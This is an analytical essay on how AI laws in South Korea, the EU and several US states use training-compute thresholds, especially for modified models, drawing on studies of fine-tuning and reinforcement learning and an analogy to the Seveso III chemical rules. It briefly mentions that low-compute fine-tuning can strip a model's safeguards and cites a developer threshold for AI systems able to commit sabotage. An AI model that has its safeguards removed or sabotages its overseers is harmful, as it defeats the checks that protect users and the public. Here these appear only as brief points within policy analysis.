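South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (Eichen, *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*). The Act leaves the compute threshold to a decree, which sets it at a cumulative 10^26 floating-point operations or more (Cooley, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, 2026).

The law firm BKL reports that the safety duties apply only if a system that reaches the 10^26 compute threshold also uses state-of-the-art technology and can have a broad and material impact. These extra conditions can exempt a system whose compute total is misleadingly high, such as a mediocre model trained with a great deal of compute. They don't help when the total is too low, because a system below 10^26 is out of scope however advanced it is.

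Korean officials have also published guidance on measuring compute. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* lists three methods: theoretical estimates, empirical or statistical estimates, and hardware logs. A developer that modifies another's model will usually have logs only for its own training, so it has to estimate the compute used in the original training run.

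The Korean approach to modified models is more explicit than the American one. According to ZwillGen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the duties normally fall on the developer that trained the system, but a downstream company may become responsible if it modifies the system substantially. Examples of substantial modification include retraining at least a third of the parameters (the text says "retaining", probably a typo), fine-tuning that changes the system's scope or risk profile, and changing its architecture.

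Retraining a third of the parameters is very different from adding a third to the compute. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, even in a short run, so a company that uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune a model trained with 2 × 10^26 retrains every parameter but adds only 0.005 per cent to the compute. A company that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones retrains none of the original parameters, however long it continues. Taken literally, the parameter test would make most fine-tuners responsible and exempt some who had used far more compute. The example about scope and risk could cover the second company, but applying it requires a judgement about the model's behaviour rather than a count.

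Few companies face this problem yet. While the decree was in draft, Asia Business Daily reported that no model in the world met the Korean standard, though the government expected some to meet it soon. Crowell & Moring later estimated that a handful of models were above 10^26. The difference may be due to new models or to different guesses about what developers have not disclosed.

### One case under five laws

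Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and an independent company trains it further with 3 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The second company trains all the weights and sells the result in all five places. Its annual revenues are $600 million, so any American state that treats it as a frontier developer also treats it as a large frontier developer.

In California, New York and Illinois, the original developer is below the threshold. If only the modifier's own compute counts, neither company has a frontier developer's duties, even though the finished model is above 10^26. The EU avoids this gap in this example because its threshold is lower. The original developer already has systemic-risk duties there, and the modifier acquires them by using more than a third of the original compute.

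A slightly smaller modification, using 2 × 10^25 operations, brings the total to exactly 10^26. That meets the Korean threshold of "at least" 10^26 but not the American ones, which require more than 10^26. The modification is also below the EU's one-third criterion. In practice, nobody can measure training compute precisely enough for the difference between "at least" and "more than" to matter.

The table returns to the modification of 3 × 10^25. The New York and Illinois rows show the position from 1 January 2027.

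| Law | Reading | What the law compares | Does it cover the modifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | One-third criterion | 3/8 = 37.5% of the original | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
| California, SB 53 | Original compute inherited | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Own compute only (slightly better fit) | 3 × 10^25 | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Original compute inherited | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
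| New York, RAISE Act | Own compute only (slightly better fit) | 3 × 10^25 | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Original compute inherited (better fit with the engrossed text) | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Own compute only | 3 × 10^25 | No |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Retraining all the weights is a substantial modification | 1.1 × 10^26 | Probably, if the system is also state of the art and has a broad impact |
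| South Korea, AI Basic Act | The modification is not substantial | 1.1 × 10^26 | No, the duties stay with the original developer, if anyone has them |

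## Whether modification compute shows how much a model has changed

The one-third criterion is an indirect test of whether a modification has significantly changed a model. The European Commission (2025) expects a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the criterion to work well, modifications below that threshold must also usually leave the model largely unchanged. The guidelines' section on modifiers cites no experiments for either assumption. Published experiments give good reasons to doubt the assumption about smaller modifications and hardly test the one about larger modifications.

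### Measuring a change in behaviour

Testing the model before and after the modification would be more direct. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, worked out how a regulator could do this. Their study is in the same Joint Research Centre collection as the one by Erben and colleagues and does not represent the Commission's position. They concede at the start that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one.

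Their preferred method compares capability profiles. An evaluator tests the original and modified models on tasks of graded difficulty, estimates the level each model reaches in four broad cognitive domains, and adds up the differences. Suppose the original is at level 3.0 in every domain. One modification raises a single domain to 3.8, for a total difference of 0.8. Another raises all four to 3.4, for a total of 1.6. If the evaluator looked only at the largest single difference, the first modification would seem bigger (0.8 against 0.4).

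Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the sum partly because it suits successive modifications. If one company raises a domain by 0.4 and the next raises it by another 0.4, the two steps add up to the overall change of 0.8. If the second company instead reverses the first one's change, the distance from the original returns to zero. Total compute, however, rises in both cases.

The study's other method compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Counting matching answers is not enough, because two accurate models will often agree even if they are unrelated. The study therefore suggests a measure called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA):

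κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products, then takes the average over all questions. The other term, c_exp, is the agreement to expect from unrelated models of the same accuracy. If every question has k options, and the models give the correct option average probabilities of p1 and p2, then

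c_exp = p1 · p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2) / (k − 1)

A score of 1 means the models always choose the same option with full confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would.

Suppose the original and the modified model each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, always with full confidence. Then c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.6533, and κ is 0.71 if they give the same answer to 90 questions but 0.13 if they give the same answer to only 70. Both models are 80 per cent accurate in either case, so a capability profile might show no change.

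Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest treating a modified model as distinct if its CAPA score falls below a fixed threshold. This is a problem for models that spread probability across several answers, because even an exact copy can score low. If a model always gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 and each of three wrong options 0.1, its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so the CAPA score, κ, is 0. A regulator would therefore need to compare the modified model's score with the original's score against itself.

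The researchers prefer capability profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can perform, and because CAPA scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. However, a profile can miss a narrow change, such as a new skill in one dangerous subject. It also doesn't measure a model's tendencies. The researchers note that these tendencies, and therefore the model's risk, could change while its capabilities stay the same, and they leave measuring tendencies to future work.

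### Compute as a substitute for testing

Because testing takes effort, Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies a company could take from its records, such as the modification's cost, its compute, the amount and variety of data, and the number of parameters changed. Each can be an absolute figure or a share of the original model's figure, so the one-third criterion is one of many possible proxies.

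The study gives several reasons why a single compute figure may not work well. Fine-tuning methods differ in efficiency, so the same compute can have different effects. Some modifications involve almost no compute, such as quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits and can make a model worse. Adding skills or knowledge is also much harder than removing them, so a threshold that is right for added skills would be too high for lost ones.

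The researchers propose a protocol to find out how well a proxy works for a particular method:

1. Choose the measures that describe the modification, such as compute or the number of bits.
2. Design experiments that vary them systematically.
3. Run the experiments on a set of models.
4. Measure how far each capability profile moves.
5. If the measures predict that movement well enough, derive a threshold for them from a threshold for the profile.

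The last step is to decide how much change is too much. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not set a threshold, because they consider it mostly a policy choice and because a regulator may first need to know how many models each threshold would cover. Their study therefore does not support choosing one-third over one-tenth or one-half.

### Large changes from little compute

The following experiments had other purposes, so their results are mostly test scores instead of capability profiles. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) describes fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Training on about 16,000 examples raised the model's average benchmark score from 54.2 to 69.4.

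This training took very little compute. Generously assuming 10,000 tokens per example and ten passes through the set, it used about 6 × 3.2×10^10 × 1.6×10^9 = 3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is 0.3 per cent of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicative minimum for a general-purpose AI model, and the original model probably took much more. The gain also depended heavily on DeepSeek-R1, whose training compute the modifier does not count. A threshold low enough to cover this run would also cover the routine fine-tuning on 50 billion tokens described earlier, which used about 0.3 per cent of its original model's compute.

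Reinforcement learning can also use a small amount of compute relative to pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sister model of DeepSeek-R1, at 3.75 per cent of its pre-training compute. The 25 per cent calculated earlier for DeepSeek-R1 is far higher, but it covers all of that model's training after pre-training.

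Fine-tuning can also remove abilities. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) investigates how fine-tuned models stop writing out their reasoning. The experiments tracked correct answers and valid reasoning separately on chemistry, mathematics and programming tasks. Each run took about a day on a single chip.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that fine-tuning that uses little compute can also weaken a model's safeguards. The Commission's test covers changes in systemic risk, so such a modification could be significant even if its compute ratio is close to zero. A threshold low enough to catch these cases would make almost everyone who fine-tunes a model a provider, so a regulator needs a different kind of test for such modifications.

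### Different results from similar compute

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave two models of similar size, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, the same reinforcement learning training on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each run had 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

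The runs used little compute. Even if every attempt had reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, generating the attempts and training the Qwen model on them would have taken roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is at most 3 per cent of the training compute of any original model above 10^23 FLOP. The compute ratio also does not show the direction of the change, which depended on the model, the training data and the task.

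The size of the change can depend on how an evaluator measures it. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and Pass@1024 is the share it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. The most common pattern in the study was a higher Pass@1 and a lower Pass@1024 after training, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a task the original Qwen model rarely solved, Pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and Pass@1024 rose from 34.0 to 51.0 per cent.

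Pass@1 and Pass@1024 can diverge because a small difference in a low success rate adds up over many attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 64 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. If training lowers its success rate to one in 10,000, that chance falls to about 10 per cent, while Pass@1 for the problem falls only from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. For a dangerous task that a user can easily retry, Pass@1024 may be the more relevant measure of risk.

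Cheng and colleagues attribute many of these results to the model shifting among strategies it could already use. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers from the original Qwen model with 16 from the trained version. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original's 16 answers to the same question. Such a strategy may be new, or the original may use it too rarely for it to appear in 16 attempts.

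The choice of data can affect the result even when the amount of training stays the same. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training on datasets of 200 to 51,200 examples, with 1 to 256 passes through the data and at most 51,200 updates. Using 200 examples 256 times takes as many updates as using 51,200 examples once. Repeating data worked better than adding more, so runs with similar compute gave different results. Each run took at most a day on one chip.

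Khatri and colleagues found that using more precise arithmetic in a model's final layer raised its projected maximum success rate from 52 to 61 per cent. The Commission's count does not depend on numerical precision, so this change would hardly affect the compute ratio.

### More compute with little further change

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours studying how reinforcement learning improves a model as compute increases. Working mainly with a model of 8 billion parameters, they measured its success on mathematics problems that they had kept out of training. The results fitted a curve that levels off:

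R − R0 = (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R0 is the starting success rate, R is the rate after using compute C, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. The table uses B = 2, close to the 2.01 that the researchers report for their own method.

| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the eventual gain |
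|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 8 | 98% |

The formula does not include the compute used to train the original model. If C_mid were 2 per cent of that compute, a modifier would have 94 per cent of the gain at a ratio of 8 per cent, and raising the ratio to one-third would add less than 6 percentage points. If C_mid were 50 per cent, the modifier would have only 31 per cent of the gain at one-third. A modifier can therefore reach a fixed ratio well after most of the change has happened, or well before.

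The curve describes a fixed set of training data, so in that respect it understates what more compute can do. A company that has reached the ceiling can train the model on a new subject and change it further. But Khatri and colleagues found that, in runs with small batches of problems, extra compute stopped improving results on outside benchmarks even while it continued to improve results on problems like those in training.

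Cheng and colleagues also extended two of their runs to nearly twice the compute. The model trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. The one trained only on mathematics kept improving roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, which means that each doubling added about the same gain. If that pattern held over the whole range, going from 1 to 2 per cent of the original compute would add as much as going from 17 to 34 per cent, with no distinct change at one-third.

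These results don't refute the Commission's expectation for modifications above one-third, because most of the runs were far below that threshold. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000 chip-hours. If each chip performed 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is a guess, the run used about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the earlier example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens.

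One of the Commission's reasons holds even if the model's behaviour barely changes. A company that has trained a model on trillions of new tokens has probably used a lot of other people's work, so it makes sense to require a copyright policy and a summary of the data. This is a reason to count new data rather than compute.

The experiments don't show whether a model that has learned from more data needs more new data before it changes significantly. If it does, that would justify dividing by the original compute and not just by the number of parameters. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, but the larger model may have started from a higher score. They list the effect of pre-training compute as a subject for future work. A proper test would modify copies of one model from different points in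 its pre-training, all in the same way, and compare how much each one changes.

### Adding a check for new risks

Hacker and Holweg accept one-third as a compute threshold but would always combine it with a review of risks. They were responding to the AI Office's draft, though they describe the threshold as a share of the original model's compute, as the final guidelines do.

They consider two simpler approaches first. A regulator could treat every fine-tuned model as substantially modified unless tests show that its risks have not materially changed. This would fit the Act's focus on risk but burden small companies. The regulator could instead ignore small modifications by default, which would be easier for companies but would miss some dangerous changes.

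Under their own proposal, the compute and consequence scanning test, a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute or if a structured review finds that the modification poses major risks. The review draws on failure mode and effects analysis, a method for ranking possible failures by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. They admit that one-third may seem high, but consider it justifiable if smaller modifications are always reviewed.

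| Modification | Compute | Result under their test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data | Below one-third | Generally not a provider |
| Fine-tuning on data that makes the model discriminate in housing or car insurance | Below one-third | Provider |
| Letting the model look up documents in an ordinary company archive | None for training | Not a provider |
| Letting it look up documents from a nuclear oversight agency | None for training | Probably a provider |

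The techniques in the last two rows leave the weights unchanged, so modification compute does not capture them. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat such techniques as changes to the surrounding system, not the model. Under their approach, the company with the nuclear documents would not have modified a model, whatever the risk.

The review also involves judgements on which reasonable people could disagree. Hacker and Holweg discuss a maintenance assistant that relies on outdated manuals and could cause workers to be injured or killed. They would not treat its developer as a model provider, because the fault lies in the choice of documents and liability law already covers it. A company interpreting "major risks" might conclude the opposite.

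Their definition of a substantial modification also leaves some cases unclear, because a modification could count as both substantial and insubstantial. They call a modification substantial if it substantially increases at least one relevant risk, and insubstantial if it worsens one risk but improves several others that matter more to the system's intended purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that general-purpose models have no intended purpose, so the second criterion is hard to apply to a model on its own.

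Another difficulty is that the modifier would carry out the review and has a reason to find nothing. Compute records are easier to check afterwards than a company's opinion about consequences. But an imperfect review could still catch a modification meant to make a model more dangerous, which the compute ratio would miss if the training used little compute.

### Legal certainty and accuracy

The European Commission responds to the criticism that compute is a poor measure of change by saying that the criterion is only indicative and forward-looking, and allows case-by-case assessment. It also says that it may revise its approach as technology and the market change, and that it wants to give companies legal certainty. A spokesperson told The Stack that the 10^23 test was fairly straightforward and should be fairly easy for companies to apply.

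That last remark, about the test for general-purpose models, is less true of the test for modifiers, who need to know another company's compute. But the one-third criterion has a practical advantage over testing behaviour, because a company can estimate its compute before training and decide whether to accept a provider's duties. With a behavioural test, it would learn whether those duties applied only after paying for the training. A clear limit also makes the duties easier to avoid, because a company can stop just below it, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* notes.

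The forward-looking argument is only a partial answer to the objection, because it depends on companies using more compute for modifications. If researchers find ways to produce the same change with less compute, as in the experiment with 16,000 examples, some significant modifications will stay below one-third or move further below it.

Case-by-case assessment could in principle correct any error, but it reduces the certainty the criterion is meant to provide. The Commission is also unlikely to examine a modification that nobody has reported. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that uncertainty about modifications and provider status persists, partly because the Act does not clearly define an AI model.

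The balance between certainty and accuracy should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. For ordinary models, where the duties are light, a simple ratio seems good enough. If the original is a model with systemic risk, a modification that uses little compute could create a serious danger that no provider has assessed. The case for adding a risk check like the one Hacker and Holweg propose is much stronger for those models.

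The check would be predictable only if its questions were narrower than theirs. The Commission could publish a short list of changes it considers significant at any level of compute, along with tests for companies to run before and after modifying a model. Companies would then know in advance what to look for, but would still have to wait for the test results.

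## What a sum of fractions would do for compute

Seveso III and the EU's rules for AI models both combine several amounts into one number and compare it with a threshold, but they differ at almost every step.

| Part of the rule | Seveso III | AI Act and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tonnes, divided by each substance's qualifying quantity | FLOP, all counted equally |
| Time | Largest amount present at any one moment | All computation spent on the model so far |
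| Kinds of danger | Three separate sums | One total |
| Small amounts | Operator may ignore isolated stores of up to 2 per cent | Modifier is normally not a provider up to one-third |
| Boundary | One site under one operator | One model, including inherited weights |

### Weighting different kinds of training

An operator must weight tonnes of different substances before adding them, whereas FLOP already share a unit. But the AI Act uses total FLOP as a sign of what a model can do, and the same amount of computation may not add the same capability at different stages.

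For pre-training, a plain total of compute is a reasonable guide to performance. Caputo (2025), in a working draft, explains that regulators can use scaling laws, which are measured relationships between compute and performance, to roughly predict what a large run will produce. Caputo argues that rules based on these predictions are becoming less reliable because developers are relying less on ever larger pre-training runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, report that many in the industry expect more use of reinforcement learning methods that need much less compute than pre-training. They cite o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't measure how much capability each operation adds.

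Suppose lawmakers copied Seveso's summation rule anyway. The limits here are invented. A developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data. The plain total is 8.5 × 10^24, below the threshold of 10^25. If reinforcement learning had its own limit of 3 × 10^24 and the other two kept 10^25, the sum would be

6/10 + 1.5/3 + 1/10 = 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.2

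and the model would be in scope. Reinforcement learning accounts for 18 per cent of the computation but 42 per cent of the sum, because each of its operations counts as much as 3.3 operations of pre-training. With a limit of 5 × 10^24 instead, the sum would be exactly 1, and with any higher limit the model would be out of scope. Lawmakers would therefore need evidence for the number itself, as well as for the general idea that reinforcement learning is more potent.

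Researchers could look for that evidence by training copies of one model further, some with pre-training and others with reinforcement learning, and finding how much of each produces the same gain on a set of tests. The ratio of those amounts would be the exchange rate. It would be usable in a law only if it stayed roughly the same across models, tasks and amounts of training.

The available results suggest that a fixed weight for each stage would not be enough. On the curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted, with the steepness used earlier, an operation performed between one and two times C_mid adds nearly 30 times as much as one performed between four and eight times C_mid. Cheng and colleagues found that the same reinforcement learning improved one model and worsened another on many tasks. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and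 the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites earlier work in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute. If the choice of data can matter that much, a fixed weight for each stage would correct only a small part of the error.

Adding the fractions is questionable too. Two toxic gases can each poison people without the other, but reinforcement learning of a language model depends on what pre-training has taught it. Under the invented limits, a network with random weights and 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning would score 1, the same as a model with 10^25 FLOP of pre-training alone. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play, but a language model that started this way might never write a sentence worth rewarding. Multiplying the two contributions would describe this dependence better than adding them.

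Separate limits would also give developers a reason to relabel their work. If a company has its model attempt problems and then fine-tunes it on the successful attempts, it could describe generating the attempts as either reinforcement learning or synthetic data. Moving 1 × 10^24 FLOP from reinforcement learning to synthetic data would leave the plain total unchanged but reduce the weighted sum to 0.6 + 0.17 + 0.2 = 0.97. Classification matters just as much under Seveso, but an independent laboratory can test whether a liquid is toxic. Equal counting avoids most such disputes, and that is a good practical reason for the European Commission to keep it.

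### Effective compute

AI developers have tried another way to adjust for unequal FLOP: measuring a model's performance and converting it into compute. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary safety policy from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called the result "effective compute". It accounts for better algorithms as well as more FLOP. If a new model performs as well on relevant tasks as the baseline model would have with K times its training compute, effective compute has increased by a factor of K.

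For example, suppose a baseline model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 50 on a test, and scaling trends indicate that it would have scored 60 with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If a new model scores 60 with 10^25 FLOP because its developers found a better training method, its effective compute is four times the baseline's, although both models used the same total FLOP.

Anthropic used the measure to decide when to test a model thoroughly. It required a new assessment when the measure had risen fourfold since the last comprehensively tested model, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The early safety policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had comparable triggers, at twofold and sixfold increases.

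The policy assigned weights to tests rather than to training. Anthropic planned to combine results from several datasets, such as coding and science, weighting each by its relevance to the dangers it was watching for. It called this an open research question. Effective compute also covered only pre-training. The company counted fine-tuning in months because it had no metric for its effect, so effective compute could not be used to convert reinforcement learning into an equivalent amount of pre-training.

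Models could also change substantially without reaching the trigger of a fourfold increase. In 2024 the company reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reach the trigger, solved 64 per cent of the problems in an internal coding evaluation, compared with 38 per cent for the earlier Claude 3 Opus.

The trigger is no longer in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company now publishes a risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, and it sets no fixed multiple. A footnote still combines compute with algorithmic efficiency, but it multiplies them, whereas Seveso adds its fractions. Three times the compute and three times the efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup".

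A regulator would need a common baseline and common tests to put effective compute into law, because a fourfold gain over one company's old model can't be compared with a fourfold gain over another's. It would also lose the predictability of a FLOP count.

Moving the threshold would be a simpler way to allow for better algorithms. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the thresholds and mentions algorithmic and hardware efficiency, while California's law requires only an annual reassessment. But greater efficiency can be a reason to move the threshold in either direction. If algorithms become twice as efficient, 5 × 10^24 FLOP will achieve what used to take 10^25, so a regulator concerned with a fixed level of danger should halve the threshold. A regulator that wants to cover only the most advanced models, as the Act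 intends, may instead have to raise it, because leading developers will combine the better algorithms with more compute. Seveso's qualifying quantities do not raise this problem, because the toxicity of a tonne of chlorine does not change over time.

### A stock and a history

A site can leave the scope of Seveso III by reducing its stock, but a model's compute total never falls. Compressing the model leaves the total unchanged, and training it to remove its knowledge of pathogens increases the total.

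Making a thousand copies of a model does not change its total training compute either, whereas a second full tank doubles the amount of chlorine. Leaving the total unchanged is correct if it is meant to indicate what one copy can do. It does not indicate what the copies can do together, or what one copy can do with more time to work on a problem. Both depend on the compute available to run them.

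Goemans and colleagues call the improvement from more running compute "inference gain". In one of their examples, a new method of combining attempts let a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters perform as well as larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. None of this extra computation counts toward the training total.

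The compute used to run models is more like a chemical stock, because the amount in use rises and falls and has a maximum. A law could limit that maximum, as Seveso does for tonnes on a site. However, the compute a company uses to run its models mostly reflects how many customers it has. A million people asking for recipes could put a harmless service over the limit, while a small group using one model to plan a cyberattack could stay far below it. If a model's weights are public, the developer doesn't know how much compute other people use to run it.

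The line between training and running a model may also disappear. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider models that keep learning after release and ask whether all the compute used to run them should count as training. If it did, a popular model's total would rise with every conversation and become a worse guide to capability.

### One total or several

Seveso has separate sums for poisoning, for fire and explosion, and for water pollution. An AI law could similarly have one sum for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons, each with a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

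Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for general pre-training, 1 × 10^24 FLOP for further training in programming and 1 × 10^24 FLOP for further training in biology. Pre-training would have to count in both sums, much as chlorine counts for both health and the environment. Each sum would be 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the model would be out of scope, even though its total compute is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP.

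Separate sums would be reasonable if the two dangers were independent and each piece of training clearly belonged to one of them. Regulators can classify chlorine by its known effects, but they would find it much harder to say which dangers a batch of training contributes to. Practice in programming, for example, might also help a model analyse biological data. Pre-training would count in every sum and is often the largest item, so the sums would usually be close to one another, and separating them would do little except exempt some models.

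Developers separate kinds of danger by what a model can do or how people use it. Anthropic currently sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers helping people with basic training to make known weapons, and the other covers replacing the rare experts needed to design new ones. The third threshold concerns AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and the fourth concerns the automation of research. The company considers each threshold separately, so a model that is close to all four has crossed none, just as a site with three sums of 0.9 is out of scope. Applying these thresholds takes more judgement than counting FLOP, but nobody has to decide whether a training run belongs to biology or programming.

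### Two rules for small amounts

The 2 per cent rule and the one-third criterion both spare companies some duties over small amounts, but for different purposes. Under the 2 per cent rule, an operator leaves a small store out of the sum. The one-third criterion determines whether a modifier is responsible for the modified model, and the modification compute counts towards that model's total either way.

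The two cut-offs also differ because 2 per cent of a qualifying quantity is the same amount on every site, whereas a third of the original model's compute depends on the model. An exemption of 2 per cent of the systemic-risk threshold would be 2 × 10^23 FLOP for every model.

Seveso also requires that the small store cannot start a major accident elsewhere on the site. An equivalent AI rule would exempt a modification only if it was small and did not make the model significantly more dangerous. This is logically the same as Hacker and Holweg's test, which adds a risk review to the one-third criterion. This condition seems the most useful part of the chemical rule to copy, because fine-tuning with little compute can weaken a model's safeguards.

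The 2 per cent rule is closer in purpose to Erben and colleagues' proposal to let providers omit minor techniques that together take less than 20 per cent of the total. Near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it would let them omit up to about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times as much as a 2 per cent rule would. But the proposal caps the combined amount a provider can leave out. Seveso has no explicit cap of this kind, so a site could leave out fifty isolated stores of 2 per cent each, which add up to an entire qualifying quantity.

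*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that narrow counting rules would let developers exploit them by leaving out substantial parts of their work. Its examples include ignoring discarded branches of development and counting only end-to-end training. This objection is stronger against excluding a whole type of work, which can grow without limit, than against a capped allowance for small items.

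### Regulating the company instead of the model

Seveso III regulates a site through its operator, whereas the AI Act starts with the model and then assigns duties to its provider. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that frameworks for advanced AI take similar approaches but differ on what to govern. Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company that develops the AI the main target of regulation. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

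One advantage is that many disputes about counting would no longer decide whether the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a developer should count computation twice if a run fails and has to restart from an earlier point. They also ask what should happen if a developer uses a model above the threshold to find a better design, then uses that design to build a model below the threshold. Under their approach, the company would regularly report new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or deploys. Between those reports, it would also report major decisions, whether or not they produced a "new" model.

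They also argue that some dangers come from the company itself. A spy might steal a valuable training method, an employee might sabotage safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal safeguard. A model's compute total would not reflect these dangers. The record of chemical accidents gives the argument some support, since the European Commission reported in 1994 that most notified major accidents resulted from managerial or organisational failings.

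Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, many of which face rules based on their size. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the list of leading AI companies to change more slowly than the models, and a high spending threshold would exempt start-ups from the rules.

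A company might try to evade the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They give more weight to the objection that dangerous capabilities could spread to companies below the limit, and admit they have no very good answer.

Under the $1 billion limit in the sample wording, a company could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and stay outside the law, even after paying for staff and experiments. At the cloud price used earlier for New York's bill, $1 billion buys about 7.2 × 10^26 operations, or 72 times the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

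A spending trigger would end the argument over modifiers' inherited compute, because each company would count only its own spending. It would still leave a gap for an original model of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a modification of 2 × 10^24, because neither company would have duties if both spent less than $1 billion a year. Annual spending can also fall, as a chemical stock can. A developer that spent $1.2 billion in 2026 and $500 million in 2027 would be covered in 2027 but not in 2028, even if millions of people still used its models.

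Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid, in which training one model with 10^26 FLOP would bring the whole company under the law. California's law already partly combines the two approaches, since its heavier duties depend on both a model's compute and the company's revenue. The hybrid covers a company's wider conduct but brings back the problem of what to count towards the 10^26 FLOP.

Goemans and colleagues would keep rules for models and add rules for companies, systems built on models, AI agents and cloud services. They acknowledge that the additions face practical, legal and technical barriers. Adding rules seems more convincing than replacing one trigger with the other, because a small company with a very capable model and a large company with poor security pose different problems.

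### Several models working together

Ball and Ramakrishnan question whether a system of dozens or hundreds of small models is less dangerous than one large model just because each small one took less compute to train. Adding up a company's training compute might address this. Suppose it has a planning model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a programming model with 3.5 × 10^24 and a biology model with 3 × 10^24. No model reaches 10^25 FLOP, but the company's total is 1.05 × 10^25.

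The total would be the same if the third model only forecast the weather and never worked with the others. If all three were fine-tuned from one base model that took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, counting the base once would reduce the total to 5.5 × 10^24. If the system consisted of a hundred copies of the planning model working together, the total would be only 4 × 10^24, because copies add no training compute. A company-wide total therefore doesn't depend on which models work together or how many copies of them run.

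Seveso, too, adds up only what a company holds at one location. The closest equivalent for AI would be the set of models that a company runs together as one system. In the example, this set would exclude the weather model and would include the biology model if it exchanged information with the other two.

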